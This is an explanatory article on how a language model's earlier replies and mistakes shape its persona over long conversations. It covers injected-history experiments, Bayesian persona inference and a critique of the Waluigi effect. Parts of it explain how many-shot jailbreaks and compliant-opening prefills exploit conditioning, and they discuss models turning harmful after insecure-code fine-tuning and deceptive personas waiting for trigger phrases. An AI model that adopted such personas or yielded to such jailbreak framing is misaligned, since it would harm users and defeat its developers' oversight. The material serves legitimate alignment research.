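# How a language model's earlier off-persona replies and mistakes shape its later behaviour in long conversations

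## How a model's replies become its own input

Chat assistants are built on large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. Over a conversation of hundreds of exchanges, an assistant's behaviour can change. It may make more mistakes, repeat itself, or write like a different character from the helpful one its developers trained. One possible reason is that each time the model answers, its input includes the replies it has already given, so a wrong or uncharacteristic reply can shape the next one. It is hard to establish how much this contributes, because several other things change as a conversation grows.

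### From predicting text to playing an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training. In the first phase, pre-training, they give the model the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article or a forum thread, and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

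Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why a model learns so much from continuing text. To continue a worked multiplication, it must be able to multiply. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to simulate in this way. Each persona has traits, habits and a level of competence, and the model can speak as a great many of them.

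A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues documents. Developers can get it to answer questions by giving it a document formatted as a dialogue, with a label marking each turn as the user's or the assistant's. The model then continues from the start of an assistant turn. Marks and colleagues describe an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made another helpful answer the most likely continuation. In post-training, developers change the model's weights by running it on such dialogues and reinforcing helpful, accurate assistant turns, while making harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. The resulting default character is the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues think post-training refines the model's picture of this character, and that the model still completes a transcript as before. They are unsure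 how complete this account is, but conversations are formatted as transcripts either way.

### Three turns with the same weights

Suppose a user asks in what year people first landed on the Moon, and the model, by an unlucky draw, answers 1968. The landing took place in July 1969. The user next asks how many years that was after President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, and then how many years before the last landing, in December 1972. With x for the user's messages and y for the replies, the model draws its three answers as follows:

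- y₁ from p(y₁ | x₁)
- y₂ from p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂)
- y₃ from p(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃)

The reply at turn t comes from p(y_t | x₁, y₁, …, x_t). Nobody retrains the model between messages, so its weights and the function p stay the same. Only the text to the right of the bar grows. At the second turn that text contains "1968", so the wrong answer, seven years, agrees with the transcript and the right one, eight, contradicts it. If the model answers seven, the third question follows two wrong statements that are consistent with each other, and four years fits them better than the correct three. The earlier replies shift the probabilities toward four, but the model may still answer correctly because its weights also carry information about the real date.

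Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its programming interface as stateless by default, which means that the developer adds the model's last reply to the conversation as an assistant message and sends the full conversation with each request. Anthropic also describes a test feature that lets the interface store the conversation, so that later requests carry only the new messages. The stored turns are still part of the conversation that the model continues. The history is all the earlier user messages and model replies that the model receives as input for its next reply.

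Self-conditioning is the influence of a model's earlier outputs on its later ones, which arises because the earlier outputs become part of its input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, to mean that errors in the history make further errors more likely. In the wider sense, self-conditioning is often useful. For example, a model depends on it to stick to an outline it wrote two turns ago. An off-persona turn is a reply that departs from the Assistant persona through an error, an uncharacteristic statement or a role being played. Self-conditioning is worrying when such a turn makes other departures more likely.

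### Four things that change at once

Researchers use the term "persona drift" when the persona expressed in a model's replies changes over a conversation, whatever the cause. Drift is easier to detect than to explain, because at least four things differ between the first turn and the fiftieth.

A model's replies make its later input longer, and a model may use a long input less well than a short one, whatever the input contains. Sinha and colleagues treat this effect of length as the main alternative explanation to self-conditioning.

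The first instructions may also lose influence as a conversation grows. Developers usually open a conversation with a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave. Transformers, the networks behind current chat models, gather information from earlier tokens through attention, a weighted average whose weights add up to one, so any weight given to new tokens leaves less for the system prompt. If all tokens received equal weight, a prompt of m tokens would get m/t of the attention in an input of t tokens. A 200-token prompt's share would fall from 20 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 2 per cent at 10,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) builds on this 1/t decline and treats drift away from instructions as a consequence of growing input, whatever the pattern of the dialogue.

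Real attention is less even. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked one attention head, one of the many units that compute such averages, in the model LLaMA2-7B through twelve conversations. The share of attention going to the system prompt dropped sharply between turns and roughly levelled off within them, whereas equal weights would produce a smooth curve. The share of attention also does not translate directly into influence on behaviour. Still, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), in its review of earlier work, cites significant drift from instructions within as few as eight rounds.

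The model may also simply be responding to the user's messages. A user may ask for a role, argue, become distressed or repeat the same demand ten times. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy may make drift worse, since training rewards models for replies that people expect and approve of. An assistant that gives in for this reason might do so even if its own earlier replies had no faults.

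The model's own replies are the remaining possible cause, but in an ordinary conversation their effect is hard to separate from that of the others. Long replies lengthen the input and dilute the system prompt, and strange replies prompt strange messages from the user. A graph of behaviour against turn number therefore cannot show which cause is responsible.

### Changing only the replies

An experimenter can pull the causes apart by editing the transcript. Take two copies of a conversation with the same system prompt and the same user messages. Under the assistant label, one copy contains replies a₁, a₂, … and the other contains b₁, b₂, …, of equal length. The experimenter then compares

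p(y_T | x₁, a₁, …, x_T) with p(y_T | x₁, b₁, …, x_T).

The two conversations have the same length, instructions and user, so any systematic difference in the final reply must come from the content of the earlier ones. An injected history is one in which experimenters have written or altered the model's replies. Injection works because the model has no separate record of what it wrote. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Sinha and colleagues used injected histories in a running-sum task, varying the share of wrong answers.

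In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models solve 627 tasks, including coding, arithmetic and database queries, while a simulated user revealed the requirements over several messages. They then replayed the same user messages, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

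That edit also shortens the input, which could have explained the gain. To check, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and by 0.068 with the padded ones, so the shorter input does not account for the improvement. Length could still have a small effect, because the difference between the two versions has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way.

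The average combines gains and losses. Erasing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on function-calling tasks, where the model must issue correct commands to other software, but lowered them by 0.133 on coding. The overall score of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, fell by 0.149. Li and colleagues also replaced replies one at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it was given the same task in one message. In 64 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But 58 per cent of the replacements made no difference, and a reply's distance from the final question was almost useless for predicting its effect. Some of the reversals are probably noise. When they ran 60 interventions with large effects three times each, 17 did not get the same result (better, worse or unchanged) every time.

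Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" removes correct partial work as well as mistakes, so this experiment shows that earlier replies affect later ones, but not that bad replies lead to more bad replies. Testing that would require two histories that both contain real answers and differ only in whether those answers are correct, or in whether they are in character.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies within logged conversations between people and ChatGPT. A second model flagged 104 of 729 replies, about 14 per cent, as contaminated by something in an earlier assistant turn, such as a false fact or a setting left over from old code. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the earlier assistant turns with random Wikipedia passages or random code of equal length and generated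 the reply again. The flagged problem disappeared in all 96. A model can hardly carry over a faulty line of code that is no longer in its input, so this result is not very surprising, but it is evidence against the idea that length alone produced the errors.

### Replies the model would not have written

In one regenerated answer, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler as if it had written it, but also called it "unrelated garbage text". This shows a weakness of the method, because an injected reply may differ from anything the model would produce, and the model may react to that difference instead of to the content the experimenter meant to test.

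Models can sometimes pick up on such differences. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) told models there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of their answer, then asked them to judge whether this had happened. It concludes that post-trained models recognise and react to their own generations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this ability is hard to measure. A model that declines to continue a transcript in which the assistant announces plans to take over the world may have detected tampering, or it may be refusing harmful content regardless of who wrote it. Experiments that inject off-persona turns have a similar ambiguity. If the model returns to its polite default, the Assistant persona may have persisted despite those turns, or the model may have discounted them as text it didn't write.

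The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of function calling in conversation, uses correct reference replies as the history at every turn and warns that these can act as worked examples and inflate scores on later turns. Wrong answers generated by formula could likewise teach a pattern more regular than any model's natural mistakes. Replies that the same model wrote in other runs of the same conversation would be safer, though the experimenter still has to choose among them.

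Because injected histories keep the user's messages fixed, they measure the direct effect of the model's earlier replies but miss any effect those replies would have by changing what the user writes next. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real user who received a different reply might have written something different back. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of work on multi-turn conversation, separates tests on fixed transcripts, which include injected histories, from interactive tasks, in which the model's choices affect what it receives later.

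### Exposure bias

The concern that a model's own output might lead it into errors is older than chat assistants. In 2015, many text generators were recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one token at a time while carrying an internal state forward. During training, such a network received the previous token of a human-written sentence at each step. In use, it received its own previous prediction instead. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake could grow quickly, because it might put the network in a state it had never encountered in training.

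Their remedy was scheduled sampling. For each token in training, the network received the true previous token with probability ε and its own prediction otherwise, and ε shrank as training went on. In image captioning, the method raised a standard score, which measures overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network trained on its own predictions from the start scored 11.2.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called the mismatch "exposure bias" and found a flaw in this kind of remedy. Training still took the correct next word from the human sentence, even after the network had written something different. If the sentence was "I took a long walk" and the network had written "I took a walk", training pushed it to write "walk" again. They instead had the network write sequences from its own predictions and rewarded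 each sequence as a whole.

Later evidence suggested that the problem was milder than many had assumed. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a transformer openings of equal length from different sources: human text, the model's own text, human text with the words shuffled, and random words. Continuations of human openings scored less than one per cent higher for quality and diversity than continuations of the model's own, and longer openings barely widened the gap. Shuffling the words lowered the scores by 6 to 10 per cent, but the model still wrote fairly good text, which He and colleagues called self-recovery.

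This work concerned tokens, because a caption or a translated sentence has no speaker whose character could slip. The worry was that one wrong word would give the network input unlike anything in its training. Sinha and colleagues regard exposure bias as a similar problem at the level of tokens, but they explain self-conditioning by what models learn to do, which is to produce the most likely continuation. When the record is full of errors, that may be another error. A model trained on web forums is familiar with text by careless and mistaken people and can continue it fluently. A comparison with Wikipedia prose, like the one He and colleagues made, was not designed to detect a change in who seemed to be writing.

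## Inferring who is speaking from what has been said

Writers rarely describe themselves, so a language model can predict their text better if it can infer their beliefs and habits from what they have already written. Several researchers think chat models use the same skill in conversations, where the writer is the assistant and many of the clues come from its earlier replies. On this view, a model behaves as if it were weighing hypotheses about who is speaking.

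### The updating rule

Suppose a model can speak as several personas, and let k stand for any one of them. The prior p(k) is the probability of persona k before the assistant's first reply, and it depends on the model's training and on the system prompt. As before, yᵢ is the assistant's reply at turn i. Let cᵢ be everything that precedes that reply, including the user's latest message. After t replies, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

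p(k | history) ∝ p(k) × p(y₁ | k, c₁) × … × p(y_t | k, c_t)

Each factor after the prior is the probability that persona k would have given that reply at that point. The sign ∝ means that one still has to divide each persona's product by the sum over all personas, so that the results add up to one. The next reply then comes from a mixture of what the personas would write, weighted by their posteriors:

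p(y_{t+1} | history) = Σₖ p(k | history) × p(y_{t+1} | k, c_{t+1})

A reply makes a persona more probable exactly when it is more likely under that persona than under the mixture of all personas. A reply that is equally likely under every persona leaves their probabilities unchanged, however odd it looks.

The rule describes a model's outputs, and a network could follow it without storing a list of personas. The rule's formal basis is a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assumed that a hidden "concept" shapes each training document, much as the conventions of a short biography shape its sentences.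 They proved that the weight of every competing concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, if each example carries enough information to outweigh the unnatural joins between examples.

The proof applies to a simplified artificial language and a model that fits its training data perfectly. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on such a language, the networks learned from examples, but the order of the examples affected the results. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory does not explain. Real models may therefore follow the rule only roughly.

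### Two bad turns and ten good ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only two personas: the Assistant, with a prior of 0.99, and a careless persona, with a prior of 0.01. An off-persona turn has a probability of 0.02 under the Assistant and 0.5 under the careless persona.

After one off-persona turn, multiplying each persona's prior probability by its chance of producing such a turn gives 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for the Assistant and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the careless persona. The careless persona's posterior probability is therefore 0.005 / 0.0248, or about 0.20. The chance that the next turn is also off-persona is then 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.5, or about 12 per cent.

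| Replies so far | Probability of the careless persona | Chance that the next turn is off-persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| One off-persona | 0.20 | 12% |
| Two off-persona | 0.86 | 43% |
| Two off-persona, then five good | 0.18 | 11% |
| Two off-persona, then ten good | 0.007 | 2.4% |

Each off-persona turn multiplies the odds of the careless persona by 25, which is 0.5 divided by 0.02. A good turn divides them by only 1.96, because the careless persona also behaves well half the time. Two off-persona turns multiply the odds by 625, and reversing that takes about ten good turns. The Waluigi argument, which holds that conversations tend to end up in a misbehaving persona, starts from this asymmetry.

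The chance of another off-persona turn cannot exceed 50 per cent here, because that is the careless persona's rate. Behaviour would get worse and then level off, unless the mixture also contained a worse persona.

Making the prior probability of the careless persona ten thousand times smaller delays the change by only about three turns. If that prior were one in a million, two off-persona turns would raise the probability to only 0.06 per cent, but five in a row would raise it to 91 per cent. In ordinary use, a model with that prior would almost never produce five such turns in a row, but someone could write them into its history.

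*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) points out that a model might, instead of mixing hypotheses, select the most probable one and answer according to that alone. In the example, the chance of an off-persona turn would then stay at 2 per cent after the first slip and jump to 50 per cent after the second. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) keeps the mixture and extends it to direct changes in a model's internal activity.

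### Requested villains and spontaneous ones

How much an off-persona turn reveals also depends on the context c, which the example has so far ignored, because each factor in the rule depends on c. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a villain threatens a hostage. A helpful assistant would write the threat with a probability of, say, 0.8, and a truly villainous persona with a probability of 0.9. Writing it raises the probability of the villainous persona from 0.01 to only about 0.011. Now suppose the same threat appears in reply to a question about train times, where the Assistant would write it with a probability of 0.0001 and the villainous persona with a probability of 0.1. The probability of the villainous persona then rises from 0.01 to 0.91.

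Evidence for this distinction comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which models trained to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code later expressed a desire to harm humans. When the request in each training example explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not become broadly harmful. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to act the part of a bully in a school play.

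*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) reports a related comparison that involved no training. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars while instructed to be a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then fed each answer back to the model, once under the original instruction and once under an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and recorded the model's surprise at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. After the first few tokens, which are hard to predict in any case, average surprise was low under the role instruction. Under the assistant instruction it was two to three times as high over the first 20 tokens, and the gap had narrowed by token 80.

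One would expect this if the model initially treated the Assistant as the most likely speaker and shifted toward the pirate as it read. G. calls that interpretation speculative, and the experiment covers one model, one question and three roles. A predictor that merely picked up on pirate vocabulary would also get better at predicting the text.

A second experiment by G. counts against the simplest version of the rule. The model wrote short news summaries under 22 personas, then took on various personas and judged whether it had written them. As a pirate it gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon only 0.30 to having written the pirate's. For distinctive personas like these, comparing how well the current persona and the true writer predicted the text did not explain the answers. Comparing the current persona with the Assistant worked much better.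 If models test hypotheses about who is speaking, the Assistant may be the default alternative rather than one persona among many.

Requested role-play could still have some effect if it went on long enough. With the probabilities above, forty requested threats would raise the probability of the villainous persona to just over one half, if each threat counted as independent evidence. But once a scene is under way, even a perfectly helpful assistant is almost certain to stay in character, so later lines are weaker evidence of which persona is speaking than the first.

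The same reasoning applies to mistakes. In the Moon-landing conversation, the wrong date led the model to answer seven years instead of eight. A careful speaker who had misremembered the date would also say seven, so the second error is hardly evidence of carelessness. Because one error can lead to another in this way, an increase in errors does not by itself show that a model has inferred a different persona. A question unrelated to the first mistake would be a better test, since a careless persona should do worse on that too.

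### Authors inside the training text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that models infer the likely author of a text and continue it as that author would. He illustrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of statements A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had one author and listed ten statements that author believed.

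Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who had written them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and 36 per cent only with an author who believed everything. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, most of the generated articles stayed on one side or the other, in about the right proportions. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author 98 per cent of the time. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, no method could do noticeably better, because one in sixteen of the all-believing authors draws the first five statements from a single side by chance.

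The network's internal state also affected what it wrote. When Andreas started it from the average state for A articles, it produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

Before it generates anything, such a model is not committed to any author. Andreas imagines a model partway through a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas have some property. If the model randomly samples "sentient" as the next word, a plausible continuation has to come from someone who believes that vegetables have feelings. The sampled word becomes information about the author, and every later word depends on it.

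Andreas also found signs of this in larger models. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38 per cent of a model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58 per cent, while one filled with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to under 20 per cent. Neither prompt covered the test questions, so the false claims made false answers more common on other subjects too. This resembles the effect of a careless persona, although researchers rather than the model had written the false claims, and the models predate today's chat assistants.

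Real models do this less reliably than the toy network. Andreas quotes a passage by a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says she always made it for them as a child, a contradiction no author with coherent beliefs would write. He also stresses that the experiments he reviews show only limited aspects of belief and intention, not general models of people.

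### From training to a single conversation

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) applied similar mathematics to AI safety, representing a model's outputs as a combination of well-behaved and ill-behaved components, much like the two personas in the example above. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model, which applies the idea to post-training. They don't claim the underlying idea as their own, and they list Andreas among those who had it earlier.

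On this account, pre-training gives a model a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence that raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the reinforced reply and lowers the weight of those that predicted something else. The result is a posterior distribution over possible Assistants rather than one fixed character.

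Most of their evidence concerns training. Besides the experiments with insecure code, they cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then wrote as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states. The training examples contained a clue about the kind of speaker, and the model generalised from it.

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the account could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained rather than malicious, the commenter argued, so the account would also have fit a model that stayed well-meaning. Someone replied that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, unlike ordinary careless code. They added that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning, since harmful behaviour becomes more common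 but is still quite rare.

The commenter is right that, under the updating rule, a malicious persona may remain improbable after the evidence. It still gains weight if it predicts the insecure code better than the mixture does. But whether it does depends on a judgement about what kind of people write such code. That judgement is easy to make after seeing the result, so it is reasonable for the commenter to prefer predictions made in advance.

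These results also provide little evidence about how much one bad reply matters in a conversation. Fine-tuning uses many examples and affects every later conversation, whereas a reply in the history stops having an influence when the conversation ends. For a single conversation, Marks and colleagues make the weaker claim that post-training leaves a distribution over Assistants, which the earlier conversation can narrow further.

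Their example is the many-shot jailbreak, a prompt that contains many sample exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They describe these exchanges as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. This fits the arithmetic, since a long run of consistent evidence overcomes even a tiny prior. But an attacker injects this history and makes it as long and uniform as possible. Two slips in an ordinary chat are far weaker evidence. The persona selection model doesn't supply the priors or probabilities needed to calculate their effect, so it predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

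### Compliant openings and mistakes

The rule also works within a single reply, because each token becomes input for the next. In some attacks on chat models, an automated search finds a string of near-gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, makes the reply begin with something like "Sure, here's instructions". Marks and colleagues think the string exploits a flaw in the network that corrupts these opening words, and doubt that it changes the model's picture of the Assistant. Once the reply has begun this way, the most likely continuation is one in which the Assistant complies. Attackers can also skip the gibberish and write the compliant opening themselves.

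This is a clear case of self-conditioning, but it need not involve a change of persona. Hardly any speaker, good or bad, would write "Sure, here's instructions" and then refuse, so consistency within the reply may be enough to explain why the model complies. If the persona had changed, the model should also comply more readily with a different harmful request later in the conversation.

Models sometimes correct a bad opening. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first said that this was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that the Assistant answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, but also that the Assistant is knowledgeable, and that the two conflicted in this case.

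How much evidence a mistake gives about who is speaking depends on its cause. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, which makes the mistake a trait of the character, or the author may not know the boiling point. Marks and colleagues attribute many of a language model's strange errors to the second kind of cause, a limit of the model itself. If a model cannot count the letters in "strawberry", it will get the number wrong even while simulating a brilliant and careful Assistant.

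The updating rule implies that such errors should do little to change the persona. A model that does not know the right count gives the wrong one a high probability under the Assistant as well, so the error is unsurprising when it appears in the history. An avoidable mistake, such as a wrong date sampled by chance when the model knows the right one, is far less likely under the Assistant and so should change the persona more. The TruthfulQA results suggest that both kinds exist. Changing the prompt turned many false answers into true ones, so the model had the knowledge to answer those questions correctly. But 42 per cent of its answers were false even with the best prompt, and some of these probably reflect gaps in its knowledge.

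### How much personas explain

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that personas explain all of that behaviour. They think a strong version of their view, in which fine-tuning only updates a predictive model on new evidence, is somewhat overstated.

Some of the evidence comes from an experiment with coin flips. A user says that the task will be a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A pure predictor would have no basis for giving a higher probability to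 the outcome the Assistant prefers. Post-training had therefore changed how the model continued even text that was not in the Assistant's voice.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, the model itself may have acquired preferences, or the model may be simulating a story in which the Assistant is a character. If it is simulating a story, k would have to stand for plots as well as personas, and a good record would be less reassuring, because some stories begin with a helpful assistant that is later corrupted.

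They also expect that much heavier post-training could teach models behaviour that does not come from any persona learned in pre-training. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their impression was that personas had not become less useful for predicting how assistants behave.

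## Whether sampling its own text makes a model drift

In the example with two personas, one off-persona turn raised the chance of another from 2.5 to 12 per cent. Even so, long conversations need not go wrong if the model predicts and updates exactly. The Waluigi argument, from a widely discussed 2023 post, concludes that they must, because a model that keeps sampling replies will eventually sample a bad one. The reason this argument fails for an exact model helps to identify what could make real models drift.

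### The rule and the characters

The Waluigi argument builds on an account of language models that the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) set out in *Simulators*, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The account compares a model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to people with opposite goals and to rocks, and have no goals of their own. Similarly, a trained predictor is a rule for continuing a text, and characters appear in the text when someone runs the rule. janus calls the rule a simulator and the things it generates simulacra, which include the personas discussed in the previous section.

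On this account, nothing in the rule preserves a character or makes it succeed. When a scene ends, its characters disappear and others take their place. Overconfident villains often fail in stories, so a model may continue a villain's story with the mistake that ruins the villain's plan. janus argues that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any aims and any level of competence up to its own. A very capable model can therefore continue a record of careless work with more careless work.

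janus also points out that during pre-training a model never produces any of the text it reads. Pre-training therefore gives the model no direct incentive to steer what it will read next. The remaining question is what happens to the mixture of characters once the model does read its own text, over hundreds of replies.

### The Waluigi argument

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Cleo Nardo, 2023) starts with a prompt in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. A reader who found this exchange on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants but lives under a tyranny that makes him hide it. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a "luigi" and the pretending Bob a "waluigi", after a video-game character and his scheming counterpart.

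Nardo uses the name "Waluigi effect" for the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes the exact opposite easier to elicit. Nardo applies this to prompts as well, and gives three reasons for it:

- Rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there discuss pink elephants.
- Traits take a lot of information to specify, but reversing them takes very little. A description that picks out a polite, honest assistant has done most of the work of picking out a rude, dishonest one.
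- Stories that introduce a hero usually introduce an antagonist with the opposite traits.

All three concern the prior, and would explain why the waluigi has a noticeable probability before the first reply. The claim about long conversations is a separate and more tentative conjecture, for which Nardo argues as follows:

1. At the start, the model's predictions are a mixture of what the luigi and the waluigi would write.
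2. Some replies, such as a declaration of love for croissants, are likely from the waluigi and almost impossible from the luigi.
3. Since the waluigi is part of the mixture, every reply has some chance of being one of these.
4. When such a reply occurs, the luigi's probability falls to about zero and stays there.
5. No reply can rule out the waluigi in the same way, because a waluigi pretending to be a luigi might write anything that a luigi would.
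6. The mixture can therefore collapse into the waluigi but never into the luigi, and a long enough conversation ends with the waluigi.

Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence. It turned rude in conversations that users published in early 2023, and in the examples Nardo had seen, it never became polite again.

Nardo connects the asymmetry between steps 4 and 5 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence a reply gives, on average, for the persona that wrote it over another persona. In the earlier example, where the Assistant slips 2 per cent of the time and the careless persona 50 per cent, a reply from the careless persona gives an average of 1.84 bits of evidence for the careless persona. A reply from the Assistant gives an average of 0.86 bits for the Assistant. Each bit doubles the odds, so evidence for the careless persona builds up about twice as fast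 when it is writing as evidence for the Assistant does when the Assistant is writing. Step 6 leaves out that evidence for the Assistant keeps accumulating while the Assistant is writing, because both figures are positive.

### The average after the next reply

A commenter on the post identified the error. A small chance of collapse at every reply makes collapse certain only if that chance does not shrink too fast, and in Nardo's set-up it does shrink, because each good reply makes the waluigi less probable. Another commenter gave a toy example. Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a probability of one half. Every A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so as long as only As appear, the chance that the next letter is B falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. It falls so quickly that half of all conversations never contain a B, however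 long they run, which matches Luigi's starting probability.

The same holds for any set of personas and any prior. Take each reply y that the model might give next, work out what the posterior of persona k would be after it, and average these posteriors using the model's own probabilities for the replies:

Σ_y p(y | history) × p(k | history, y) = Σ_y p(k | history) × p(y | k, history) = p(k | history)

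The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities that persona k gives to all possible replies add up to one. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. In the earlier example, the careless persona starts at 0.01. An off-persona turn, which has a probability of 0.0248, raises it to 0.2016, and a good turn lowers it to 0.0051:

0.0248 × 0.2016 + 0.9752 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.01

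Even after a slip, rare large rises in the probability of the careless persona cancel out frequent small falls. If that probability is 0.20, a second off-persona turn has a 12 per cent chance of occurring and would raise it to 0.86, while a good turn would lower it to 0.11, so the average is still 0.20. The first slip has a lasting effect on the behaviour one should expect, but later replies do not, on average, make that effect larger.

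Each conversation still settles on one persona. In about 1 per cent of conversations, the probability of the careless persona approaches one as replies accumulate, and in the rest it approaches zero. The probability reaches 0.5 at some point in at most 2 per cent of conversations, because a non-negative martingale that starts at 0.01 has at most a 0.01/0.5 chance of ever reaching 0.5.

In an exact predictor, self-conditioning gathers off-persona replies into the same few conversations without making them more common overall. Their share across all conversations is 2.5 per cent at both the first turn and the hundredth, although someone who reads only the conversations that went wrong will find that one slip was often followed by others. A rise in the average share with turn number must therefore have another cause, and self-conditioning may be present even when the average stays flat.

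### Nardo's concessions

In the comments, Nardo accepted that the critics might be right about the mathematics. Nardo now suggested that pre-training and post-training would have eliminated waluigis that misbehave at random half the time, leaving ones that are deceptive from the start, each waiting for a different phrase to trigger it. Nardo also doubted that "attractor", the post's term for the waluigi state, was the right word. Nardo had meant that the luigi's probability grows slowly and reversibly, whereas the waluigi's can jump to nearly one at a single token and stay there. In a later comment, Nardo wrote that the change to a waluigi is not inevitable, and that a conversation can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever.

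The revised waluigi argument is harder to dismiss, because a persona whose conduct changes over time can make behaviour worse without violating the martingale property. Suppose the careless persona acts exactly like the Assistant for ten replies and then starts slipping half the time. The first ten replies can't distinguish the two, so the careless persona's probability stays at 0.01 however good those replies are. The share of off-persona replies is 2 per cent during those ten replies and rises to 2.5 per cent at the eleventh. Still, a persona with a prior of 1 per cent can take over only 1 per cent of conversations by this route. For most long conversations to end badly, the model would have to start out giving most of its probability to stories in which the helpful assistant is a fraud.

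How likely such stories are depends on the training text. One commenter thought that a good character in fiction is more likely to turn out to have been deceitful than a villain is to reform. Another replied to a similar point that writers usually plant clues before a twist, so a line without a clue should make a twist slightly less likely. Neither gave figures, and fiction may be a poor guide to the behaviour of a model that has since read, or been trained on, many transcripts of assistants that stayed helpful to the end.

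### Messages that the model did not draw

The martingale result holds only if the model draws each new piece of text from the same probabilities it uses for updating. User messages do not meet this condition, because a person writes them. The updating rule in the previous section used only the assistant's replies as evidence about its persona. But in stories and transcripts, people speak differently to a gangster than to a librarian, so the user's words may also be evidence.

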